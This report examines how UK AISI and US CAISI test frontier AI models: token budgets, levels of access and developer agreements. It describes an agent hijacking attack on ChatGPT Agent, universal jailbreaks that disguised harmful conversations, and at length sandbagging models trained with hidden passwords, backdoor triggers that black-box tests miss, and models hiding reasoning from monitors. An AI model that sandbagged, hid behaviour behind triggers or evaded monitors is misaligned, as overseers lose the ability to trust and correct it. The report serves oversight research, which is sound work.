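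AISI tried the tool on public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and writing. In all nine combinations of scoring type and model performance, the tool cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the statistics behind the tool.

The tool will probably save less on dangerous-capability tests. A question in a mathematics benchmark takes little computing, so testers can plan many repeats and then drop most of them. AISI acknowledges that there is less to cut when a plan has only 5 or 10 attempts at each task. The tool also doesn't shorten the attempts that remain, so each attempt at a long cyberattack takes as much computing as before. But those attempts use so much computing that skipping even a few is worthwhile.

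AISI is also working on ways to use shorter runs to predict how a model would do with a large computing budget. That could save much more computing, but it is risky if some tasks become solvable only late in a long attempt.

Irregular suggests choosing the token budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This cost is very high with a tiny budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success shows how cheaply someone could carry out an attack. It is less useful for finding the most a model can do, because an attacker with plenty of money could use a larger budget.

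### What the December test cost

The Zero Energy test, in which OpenAI's two Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, shows what one long task costs. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes.

At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in total, and the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. Setting up the test took much more work, as AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a network isn't the same job as breaking into one, though some news reports compared those five months with the model's five hours.

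The models had their safeguards off and no defenders to evade, and the set-up error gave them a further advantage. They had no login details, but they were in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test those two abilities separately in the next version.

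Other conditions are harder to interpret. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but less to search through. AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test every time, but according to Thesis9, AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. So its failures don't prove that it can't break into the network.

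### Money, rate limits or time

At these prices, money is rarely the main problem. The $10,000 test in the example would cost a thousandth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget and a much smaller share of AISI's. Money would matter more if token limits kept growing. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. If costs rose in proportion to the token limit, an attempt of that size would cost about $200 and the example test about $200,000. Ten such tests a year would take a fifth of CAISI's budget, though AISI could still afford them.

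Rate limits, the caps a supplier sets on how much text a customer can process in a given time, could be a bigger obstacle. If every attempt in the example used its full budget, the test would need 50 billion tokens. Finishing in four days would mean processing over 500 million tokens an hour. Spending more doesn't help if the developer won't raise the limit.

Time is usually the tightest constraint before a release. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take about seven and a half days one after another, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time. A team whose rate limit prevents it from doing this may not finish in time.

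Running attempts side by side doesn't make any single attempt faster. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took almost two days, so in a four-day window AISI could have run two batches, one after the other, with almost no time to spare. If the testers found a mistake on the third day, they couldn't fix it and rerun the test before the window closed.

Testers could save time by replacing one long attempt with many short ones that run at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, splitting a fixed number of tokens into ten shorter attempts added 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 to 6 on the mathematics and software benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. Long cyberattacks are probably more like the software tasks, because each step depends on the ones before, so short attempts would be less useful for the tests where testers most need to save time.

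The time pressure may explain why AISI has learned so much about budgets from models that were already public. Almost all the models in McFadyen and colleagues' paper were public, so the researchers could take as long as they needed. Mythos Preview was an exception, since Anthropic gave AISI access to it specifically for testing. Testers can learn from studies of released models how large a budget they need, but they still have limited time to use it when testing a model before release.

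AISI's published costs for Zero Energy show the value of the models' tokens, but not whether AISI or OpenAI paid for them. Either could easily have paid such small sums. Who decides how many tokens the testers can use matters more than who pays. If a developer provides free tokens but limits the amount, that limit becomes the token budget and could make the developer's own model look less capable.

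## What can testers learn at each level of access to a model?

Developers control how much testers can ask a model and how much of it they can see and change. A testing team may get the same access as an ordinary customer, or it may be able to watch the calculations inside the model and retrain it. Each extra kind of access lets testers answer a question they could otherwise only guess at, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

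In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to give developers and testers a common way to describe access. They separate what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also see the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works), calculate how changing any weight would affect the output, and retrain the model however they like. Grey-box access falls in between. The researchers combined model access, information and time into three overall levels.

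| Level | Model access | Information | Working days | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals and the model's written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including training on the testers' own examples | Substantial | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 | Release decisions that depend on the tests |

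The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. Both tests were shorter than the lowest level requires.

### The public product

Testers who have only the public product can find out what a customer, or an attacker posing as one, could do with it. This access costs the developer almost nothing.

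CAISI did useful work this way in July 2025, when it attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, but it attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted text gives the agent new instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

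Public access is much worse for measuring what a model can do, because refusals, filters and rate limits interfere with testing, and the developer may ban an account that keeps attacking the model's safeguards.

### An unreleased model

Access before release lets testers warn a developer while it can still change or delay the product. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review could still find problems, but AISI missed the period before launch when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards.

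Early access can also cover several versions of a model or its safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers kept finding weaknesses before and after release. For example, they found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the safeguards, which disguised harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because patching that one method would have left similar ones open.

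When testers get a model before release, the developer has to spend staff time supporting them and risks a leak or a delayed launch. The version they test may also differ from the one the public gets, because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of development.

### A version with its safeguards off

Testers with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests can tell whether the standard version fails a task because it can't do it or because it refuses. If they can also switch each filter on and off separately, they can work out which safeguard stopped an attack.

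Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then improve it until it got past stronger defences. They could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt, so they knew how close it had come to succeeding.

OpenAI gave AISI similar access to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, starting in May 2025. AISI could use models with some guardrails removed, get selected protections turned off, and test without worrying about account bans. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI's account describes this level of access only for AISI, not for CAISI.

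AISI has kept getting such versions. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, along with a newer model from an unnamed developer, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even without safeguards, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs when AISI asked it to break out of a simulated sandbox.

Some models may also appear to cooperate while doing worse than they can. Testers call this sandbagging, and it can be accidental or deliberate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse may remove only its open refusals, so the model could still sandbag.

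Developers take a bigger risk when they share these versions. A dishonest tester could use one to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help other attackers.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can help testers work out whether a model failed because it misunderstood the task, decided to refuse or deliberately did badly. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access because the model produces the reasoning as text. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could use the full text to train their own models.

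OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the monitor models that watched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for misuse. This could show the testers why a monitor had missed an attack. AISI also seems to have had access to the reasoning of some of the models under test themselves, because it has since tested whether models can leave specified things out of their reasoning.

This evidence may be losing value. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The hope is that a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily hide a plan there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent. In December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported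 that several of the useful properties were already weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

### What black-box testing can miss

In 2024 Stephen Casper and others argued that black-box access wasn't enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, explain that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Researchers have since worked out part of this argument mathematically and tested it in an experiment.

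The mathematics comes from *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). Suppose one model is safe, and another gives exactly the same answers unless an input contains a trigger, which makes it do something harmful. The trigger is rare in tests but common in real use. Until a test contains the trigger, the two models produce identical results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

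If each test has a chance ε of containing the trigger, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m. Suppose a trigger sets off the behaviour once in 10,000 uses on average. A team that runs 5,000 tests has a 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, chance of never seeing it. The team would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people used the model a million times a day, the behaviour would appear about 100 times a day at the same rate.

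Srivastava also calculates that, in the worst case, the average error in an estimate of the risk is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the share of real uses that contain the trigger and L is how much more harmful the model is when triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the trigger appears in one real use in five and always causes harm, so that δ is 0.2 and L is 1. The safe model then never causes harm, while the other causes harm in 20% of its uses. After 5,000 tests, any method of estimating the harm rate would be off by at least 3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

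Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't solve the problem if the triggers are scattered without any pattern. The chance of finding one is still at most the number of tests multiplied by the trigger rate, or 50% in this example. A trigger can also work like a password that only an attacker can calculate, which would leave testers with almost no chance of finding it in any practical number of tests.

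These results rest on several assumptions:

- The testers see only outputs and can't sample from real use.
- The unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one when there is no trigger.
- When there is a trigger, the difference is unmistakable.
- The 61% calculation also requires independent tests that each have the same chance of containing the trigger.
- The password result relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, and on testers being unable to calculate the trigger themselves.

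Srivastava's models are worst cases, and he doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them.

Real testing can be easier than this because testers look for suspicious inputs instead of picking them at random, and a real model may show signs of a hidden behaviour. It can be harder if the trigger depends on the task, since 5,000 attempts at the same 100 tasks are then more like 100 tests than 5,000. It can also be harder if the model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, because a test it detects may never set off the behaviour.

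Grey-box access helps testers measure how often a model gives a rare response to a particular input. Developers can share the probability the model gave to each possible next token, so testers need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often the response would occur. These probabilities don't help testers find a trigger they never tried. Sharing them is also a risk for developers, because outsiders have used such probabilities to work out details of a model's design.

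### Training the model further

Fine-tuning can show whether a model did poorly on a test because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use it. During training, each correct example slightly changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce a similar answer. Teaching a model a new subject usually takes many examples, but a few may be enough to get it to use knowledge it already has.

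Suppose a model scores 20% on a biology test. Testers train it on one correct answer, and its score on the other questions rises to 60%. One answer can't have supplied most of the biology, so the model probably had much of that knowledge already. Some of the gain may not be a sign of deliberate underperformance, though, because the example could have shown the model what format to use or how carefully to work.

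Testers who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals by training it on examples that comply with harmful requests. Researchers have tested hidden abilities with "password-locked" models, trained to do badly unless the input contains a password. In earlier studies, training on a few correct examples recovered the locked abilities without the password.

Testers can train a model on their own examples without having its weights. They send the examples to the developer, which trains a copy and lets them use it through an API. For tests of dangerous abilities, though, the developer has to accept examples that it would normally block. The trained copy may have few safeguards left, and the examples could help an attacker if they leaked. This method matters most for models that users can train themselves, including open-weight ones, because attackers could do the same.

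AISI asked for fine-tuning access in 2024. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had already offered outside testers a form of it in 2023. But in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed fine-tuning access among the things they had given AISI or CAISI.

Fine-tuning has limits even when testers can do it. Training a reasoning model on examples from another model may disrupt the way it works. For open-ended tasks such as research, there may be nobody who can write an ideal answer to train on. Testers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts, but they would need a reliable way to judge those attempts. A model that always held back would also give them no good attempts to reward. A model could also perform well only when it detects that it is being trained, then hold back again afterwards.

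### AISI's sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well each kind of access reveals hidden ability. They set up a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models were sandbagging. The red team made both from Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained them to imitate a much smaller Llama unless they received a hidden password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was a small difference in the spacing of the text that described its tools.

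The other three were honest, but the red team designed them to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages as it reasoned. Yew was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model doing badly.

In the first round, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at the models' activations, but couldn't train them. It classified only Oak correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

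In the second round, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It mainly trained a model on a single correct answer that Anthropic's Claude Opus had written for the test in question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared Maple. It ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on a hacking challenge. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking, and the team wrongly cleared it. Overall, the team judged two of the five models correctly.

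The researchers compared ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Access | Method | Effect on the sandbagging models | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak | Many |
| Black-box | Trying different prompts | Missed Cedar, helped catch Oak | Many |
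| Black-box | Getting the model to write the user's messages | Neither model gave itself away | Results varied between honest models |
| White-box | Probes for deception | Flagged Cedar, missed Oak | Some, often from double negatives |
| White-box | Probes for sandbagging* | Flagged Cedar on some tasks, missed Oak | Unclear |
| White-box | Adding random noise to the weights* | Small, unreliable gains | Yes |
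| White-box | Sparse autoencoders* | Found some suspicious features | Possible |
| Training | One answer from the same test | Recovered the hidden ability of both | Some |
| Training | Answers from a different test | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak | Some |
| Training | Training not to refuse | No gain | None |

A probe is a simple program trained to detect a pattern in a model's activations, such as the pattern that appears when the model outputs a false statement. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into separate features that people can try to interpret.

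Training on one answer from the same test worked best, but Taylor and colleagues found it better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, still gained 10 points on a hard science test. The method could also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking challenge after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13.

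Removing sandbagging may be enough for a government that wants to know what a model can do. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. It also says that the promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

The game was small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same original, and its tasks had clear right answers. A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. But a real model might have to reason about when to hold back, and testers could catch it by reading that reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about this because the red team had trained the behaviour into them directly. They are most like models from a developer that deliberately tries to fool its testers.

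### Looking inside the model

White-box access can reveal things that a model's answers don't show. The transcripts of one model, Cedar, looked innocent, but its activations pointed towards deception on many tasks. The blue team saw this evidence in the first round but didn't trust it enough to change its mind.

That caution was understandable, because the same kind of probe reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives and didn't work on Oak. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier research update, AISI reported that its probes did worse on models trained to sandbag than on models that researchers had simply told to underperform. AISI also searched records of its past tests for obvious sandbagging and found none, though some models had noticed they were being tested or had quietly avoided a task.

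Srivastava argues that a reasonably accurate probe can avoid the problem of rare triggers. But in his calculation, the white-box testers can also sample from real use, where the trigger is common. Black-box testers with those samples would soon come across the trigger too, so part of the advantage comes from the samples rather than from seeing inside the model.

White-box access is the riskiest kind for a developer, since testers might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Developers could reduce the risk by running the testers' tools on their own servers or having testers work on site. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside testers had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. AISI worked with open-weight models in the sandbagging game.

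### Documents and internal test results

Documents help testers decide what to test and check whether the developer's claims are plausible. If testers know how much of the training data covered dangerous biology, for example, they can choose which abilities to test for. Full records of a developer's own tests can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Such documents may also contain trade secrets and details of safeguards that attackers could use.

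Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited content. OpenAI gave AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public details of both companies' safeguards. The documents the companies shared mainly cover safeguards rather than how they trained their models. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outside testers more than a general description of its training data.

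A developer can also share a conclusion without the evidence. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit testing organisation, that OpenAI's own results didn't contradict METR's. Sharing only the conclusion reveals very little to competitors, but METR had to trust OpenAI's statement.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits on a four-level scale, with higher levels relying less on the company's word. The scale covers the whole company as well as its models. Most outside assessments today are at or below the first level. The second requires more private information, and the researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the researchers say the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible.

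### How far black-box testing can go

When a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, testers don't need to see inside it. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network with their safeguards off, and information about their activations wouldn't make that result less convincing. Deeper access matters mostly when a model fails at a task or behaves well, because testers then have to decide whether to trust the result.

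Black-box testing can also measure progress in safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI staff took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 advanced models in two years. Outside testers rarely saw inside closed models during that time.

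Misbehavior is harder to detect when a model tries to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company openly. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models. AISI's blue team had a much harder job because its opponents had trained Cedar and Oak to look like weaker models.

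Extra access is also less useful if testers don't have time to use it. The blue team could train the models in the second round, but it missed Oak because it didn't get round to the one task that would have exposed it. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a safeguards-off version and a higher token budget would probably have taught it more than activations that its staff had no time to analyse.

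## On what terms do developers lend models, and who decides what is published?

Developers lend AISI and CAISI unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In the public parts of these agreements, developers promise access but commit to very little about when it starts, how long it lasts or which version of a model the testers get. The public parts also don't specify who may publish the results. In the United States, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing.

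### From a summit pledge to signed agreements

Around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers first pledged to let AISI test their models. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that testing should cover abilities that could do harm.

Developers kept the pledge unevenly. Haven found in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models already on the market, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before release. Some obstacles were practical. A company had to fit the tests into its launch schedule without knowing how long a new government team would take, and more and more countries were setting up institutes that wanted access.

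The American government got its first formal agreements on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what both sides intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI's predecessor would get each company's "major new models" before and after release. It planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Haven pointed out that the full agreements weren't public. The announcement included no penalty for ignoring a bad result and didn't define which results would require a company to act.

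In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". Neither statement identifies which terms changed.

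In 2024 NIST described the agreements as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy, but in 2026 it put national security first and added that the agreements help the government understand how American AI compares with other countries'. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST didn't name the models or explain what counts as an evaluation, so outsiders can't check the total against published reports. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, which the number of evaluations doesn't measure. It also says that every major American developer now takes part, but Meta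 and Amazon, which train their own models, weren't among the five companies named.

#### Britain's deal with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has let AISI test its models since November 2023, and it signed two broader agreements with Britain in December 2025. DSIT published the wider of the two in full as *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Microsoft made agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May 2026.

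Testing is a small part of Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK government, which Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reported mainly as a deal about science and clean energy. DeepMind and the science department, DSIT, agreed to explore a version of Google's Gemini models for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. British scientists will get priority access to DeepMind's scientific models. DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and a fuller exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

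The agreement runs for 36 months, is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money. Signing it is not supposed to help or hurt Google when it competes for government contracts. That clause is justified because the department that houses AISI also wants DeepMind's help with public services. The clause covers only contracts, though. If AISI found a serious weakness in a Gemini model that the government was putting into schools, the department would have reason to want the matter handled quietly. Nothing suggests this has happened.

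The other agreement, between DeepMind and AISI, covers joint research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write for DeepMind that the company will share models, data and ideas, and that the two teams will publish together. The teams plan to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI that follows instructions can still harm people's wellbeing, and how AI might affect the labour market. UK AISI describes the exchange as "two-way" in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

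Joint research with DeepMind should improve AISI's testing, since AISI's staff will learn how DeepMind's models work from the people who build them. But AISI will also be writing papers with a company whose products it tests. Co-authors normally have to agree on a text, so DeepMind will have a say in joint papers that it shouldn't have in test reports.

### What the terms leave to the developer

The table shows what the public texts contain. The British column comes from a full agreement, while the American columns come from announcements of agreements that may contain further terms.

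| Term | US with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | UK with Google DeepMind, 2025 | US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | "Major new models" | "Frontier models" | Frontier models |
| Version | No commitment | No commitment | Frequently one with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Timing | Before and after release | "Priority" access, no dates | Before and after release |
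| Minimum test period | None given | None | None given |
| Confidentiality | Nothing public | Data protection rules only | Allows classified testing |
| Developer's review of drafts | Nothing public | No clause | Nothing public |
| Right to publish | Nothing public | No clause | Nothing public |
| Duration | Nothing public | 36 months | Nothing public |

#### Which version

The first joint test under the American agreements shows why the version matters. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, using an early version that did not yet have all the safeguards planned for the public one. This version had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher,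 and made no claims about other versions.

By 2026 developers were "frequently" giving CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST. That is better access than the 2024 announcement described, but developers choose to give it and could presumably decline for a particular model.

#### How long

The known test periods are short, at four days for GPT-6.2 Astra and less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The o1 testers reported a "limited period of access" without giving its length. They wrote that a longer test with more resources could have led to clearer conclusions.

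Work on safeguards has lasted longer, as it did with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Developers benefit directly from it because testers find flaws for them to fix. They gain less from a test showing that a model is good at hacking, which may be why those tests last only days, though there are too few known cases to be sure.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that a June 2026 US executive order calls for a framework in which developers can volunteer models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only two would still be within the limit.

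#### Confidentiality, drafts and publication

Testers see trade secrets, so a developer will want some promise of confidentiality. The only data rules in the DeepMind agreement concern privacy, but it also allows for "existing or future binding agreements", which could include an unpublished confidentiality contract. The agreement has no clause against logging AISI's test questions, though AISI has asked developers to guarantee that they won't do this.

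In the o1 test, the two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the model's release. This gives a company time to fix problems and prepare its response. According to the institutes' list of steps, their own staff reviewed the results and wrote the report. The list includes no approval by OpenAI. Whether OpenAI had a right to comment on the draft is not public.

Developers can also publish their own account first. OpenAI released its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI's Zero Energy results came out, and in the meantime the public had only OpenAI's report.

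#### The right to stop

The DeepMind agreement isn't binding, so DeepMind could stop lending models to AISI without breaking any legal duty. Doing so would do some harm to its reputation, and perhaps to its relations with the government. The British government could end the agreement just as easily, but it would lose access that it can't get anywhere else.

There are reasons to keep the terms loose. NIST says the American agreements are flexible so that both sides can respond quickly as AI changes, and a list of models and methods written in 2024 would already look dated. Companies might also refuse to sign anything stricter. But the side that holds the model usually decides any question the agreement leaves open.

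Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that joining shows responsibility and increases demand in a security market driven partly by fear. SecureWorld expects voluntary schemes to reflect both the public's interests and those of the companies that help shape them.

### Who told the public about the 2025 safeguards work

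OpenAI and Anthropic say their 2025 work with AISI and CAISI led OpenAI to fix flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. Anthropic also patched simpler weaknesses that let users disguise a request or mislead the safeguards about it, according to SecureWorld.

The public knows most of this from the companies. In September 2025 both published posts about the work, and the governments issued short notices that referred readers to those posts for details. AISI said it was "pleased" that the companies had shared what they learned. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements".

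There are good reasons to let the company publish first, because it knows when it has fixed a flaw, and a government that described an open one would be helping attackers. But this also lets the company choose which flaws the public hears about. Readers learned about problems the companies had fixed, but could not tell whether the testers had reported others that the companies left unfixed.

CAISI's purpose may also affect what it publishes. According to NIST's notice, CAISI's job is to protect American companies from AI security risks, and it had been assisting American developers for a year. A team with that job would naturally report a flaw to the developer first and leave publicity to the developer.

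### Do the terms shape the findings?

The terms limit what testers can find. In the o1 test, the American institute used 40 public hacking challenges and allowed ten attempts at each, with 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best of the other models tested. On AISI's own challenges, o1 did worse than the best comparison model at the easier level (79% against 90%) and tied with it at the next level (46%). Because the testers had an early version and little time, they couldn't be sure how much better o1 might do after more work on prompts and tools. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, which could understate what the model can do.

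Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the American institute by reading records of the model's attempts. Their help added depth without giving OpenAI more influence.

It is much harder to tell whether developers have softened or blocked findings. There is no public evidence that they have, but outsiders would not see a finding that testers dropped. AISI has published results that developers might not like, including its December 2026 warning that models are becoming harder to monitor. Its Zero Energy results are weaker evidence of independence, because a report that a model broke into a well-defended network raises safety concerns but also advertises how capable the model is.

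Developers are more likely to influence testers through the prospect of future access than by asking for changes. A testing team that wants early access to a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Publishing specific numbers and methods makes it harder for testers to soften a result unnoticed, but it does less to stop them from choosing gentler topics to test.

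#### What system cards include

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model, and the developer decides which outside findings to include. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that two recent cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credits CAISI with any.

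Transformer sees this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work. That may be true, since AISI has more than three times as many staff. But CAISI may have focused on the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, or reported its findings in classified settings, or the companies may have left its findings out. CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so it has the skills. The cards are therefore weak evidence about CAISI's ability and a poor substitute for reports from CAISI itself.

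#### What METR could disclose

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, through acting on aims their developers never intended. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

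METR also concluded that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would judge from the public evidence.

The o1 testers declined to make this kind of judgement, writing that their results shouldn't be read as a sign that any model was safe or fit for release. METR instead judged whether the evidence supported a company's safety argument. It also told readers which way the private evidence pointed without publishing it. Governments could do the same with secret material, if their agreements allow it. But METR depended on Anthropic for the private examples, so it could judge only what Anthropic chose to show.

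### The halt to CAISI's reports

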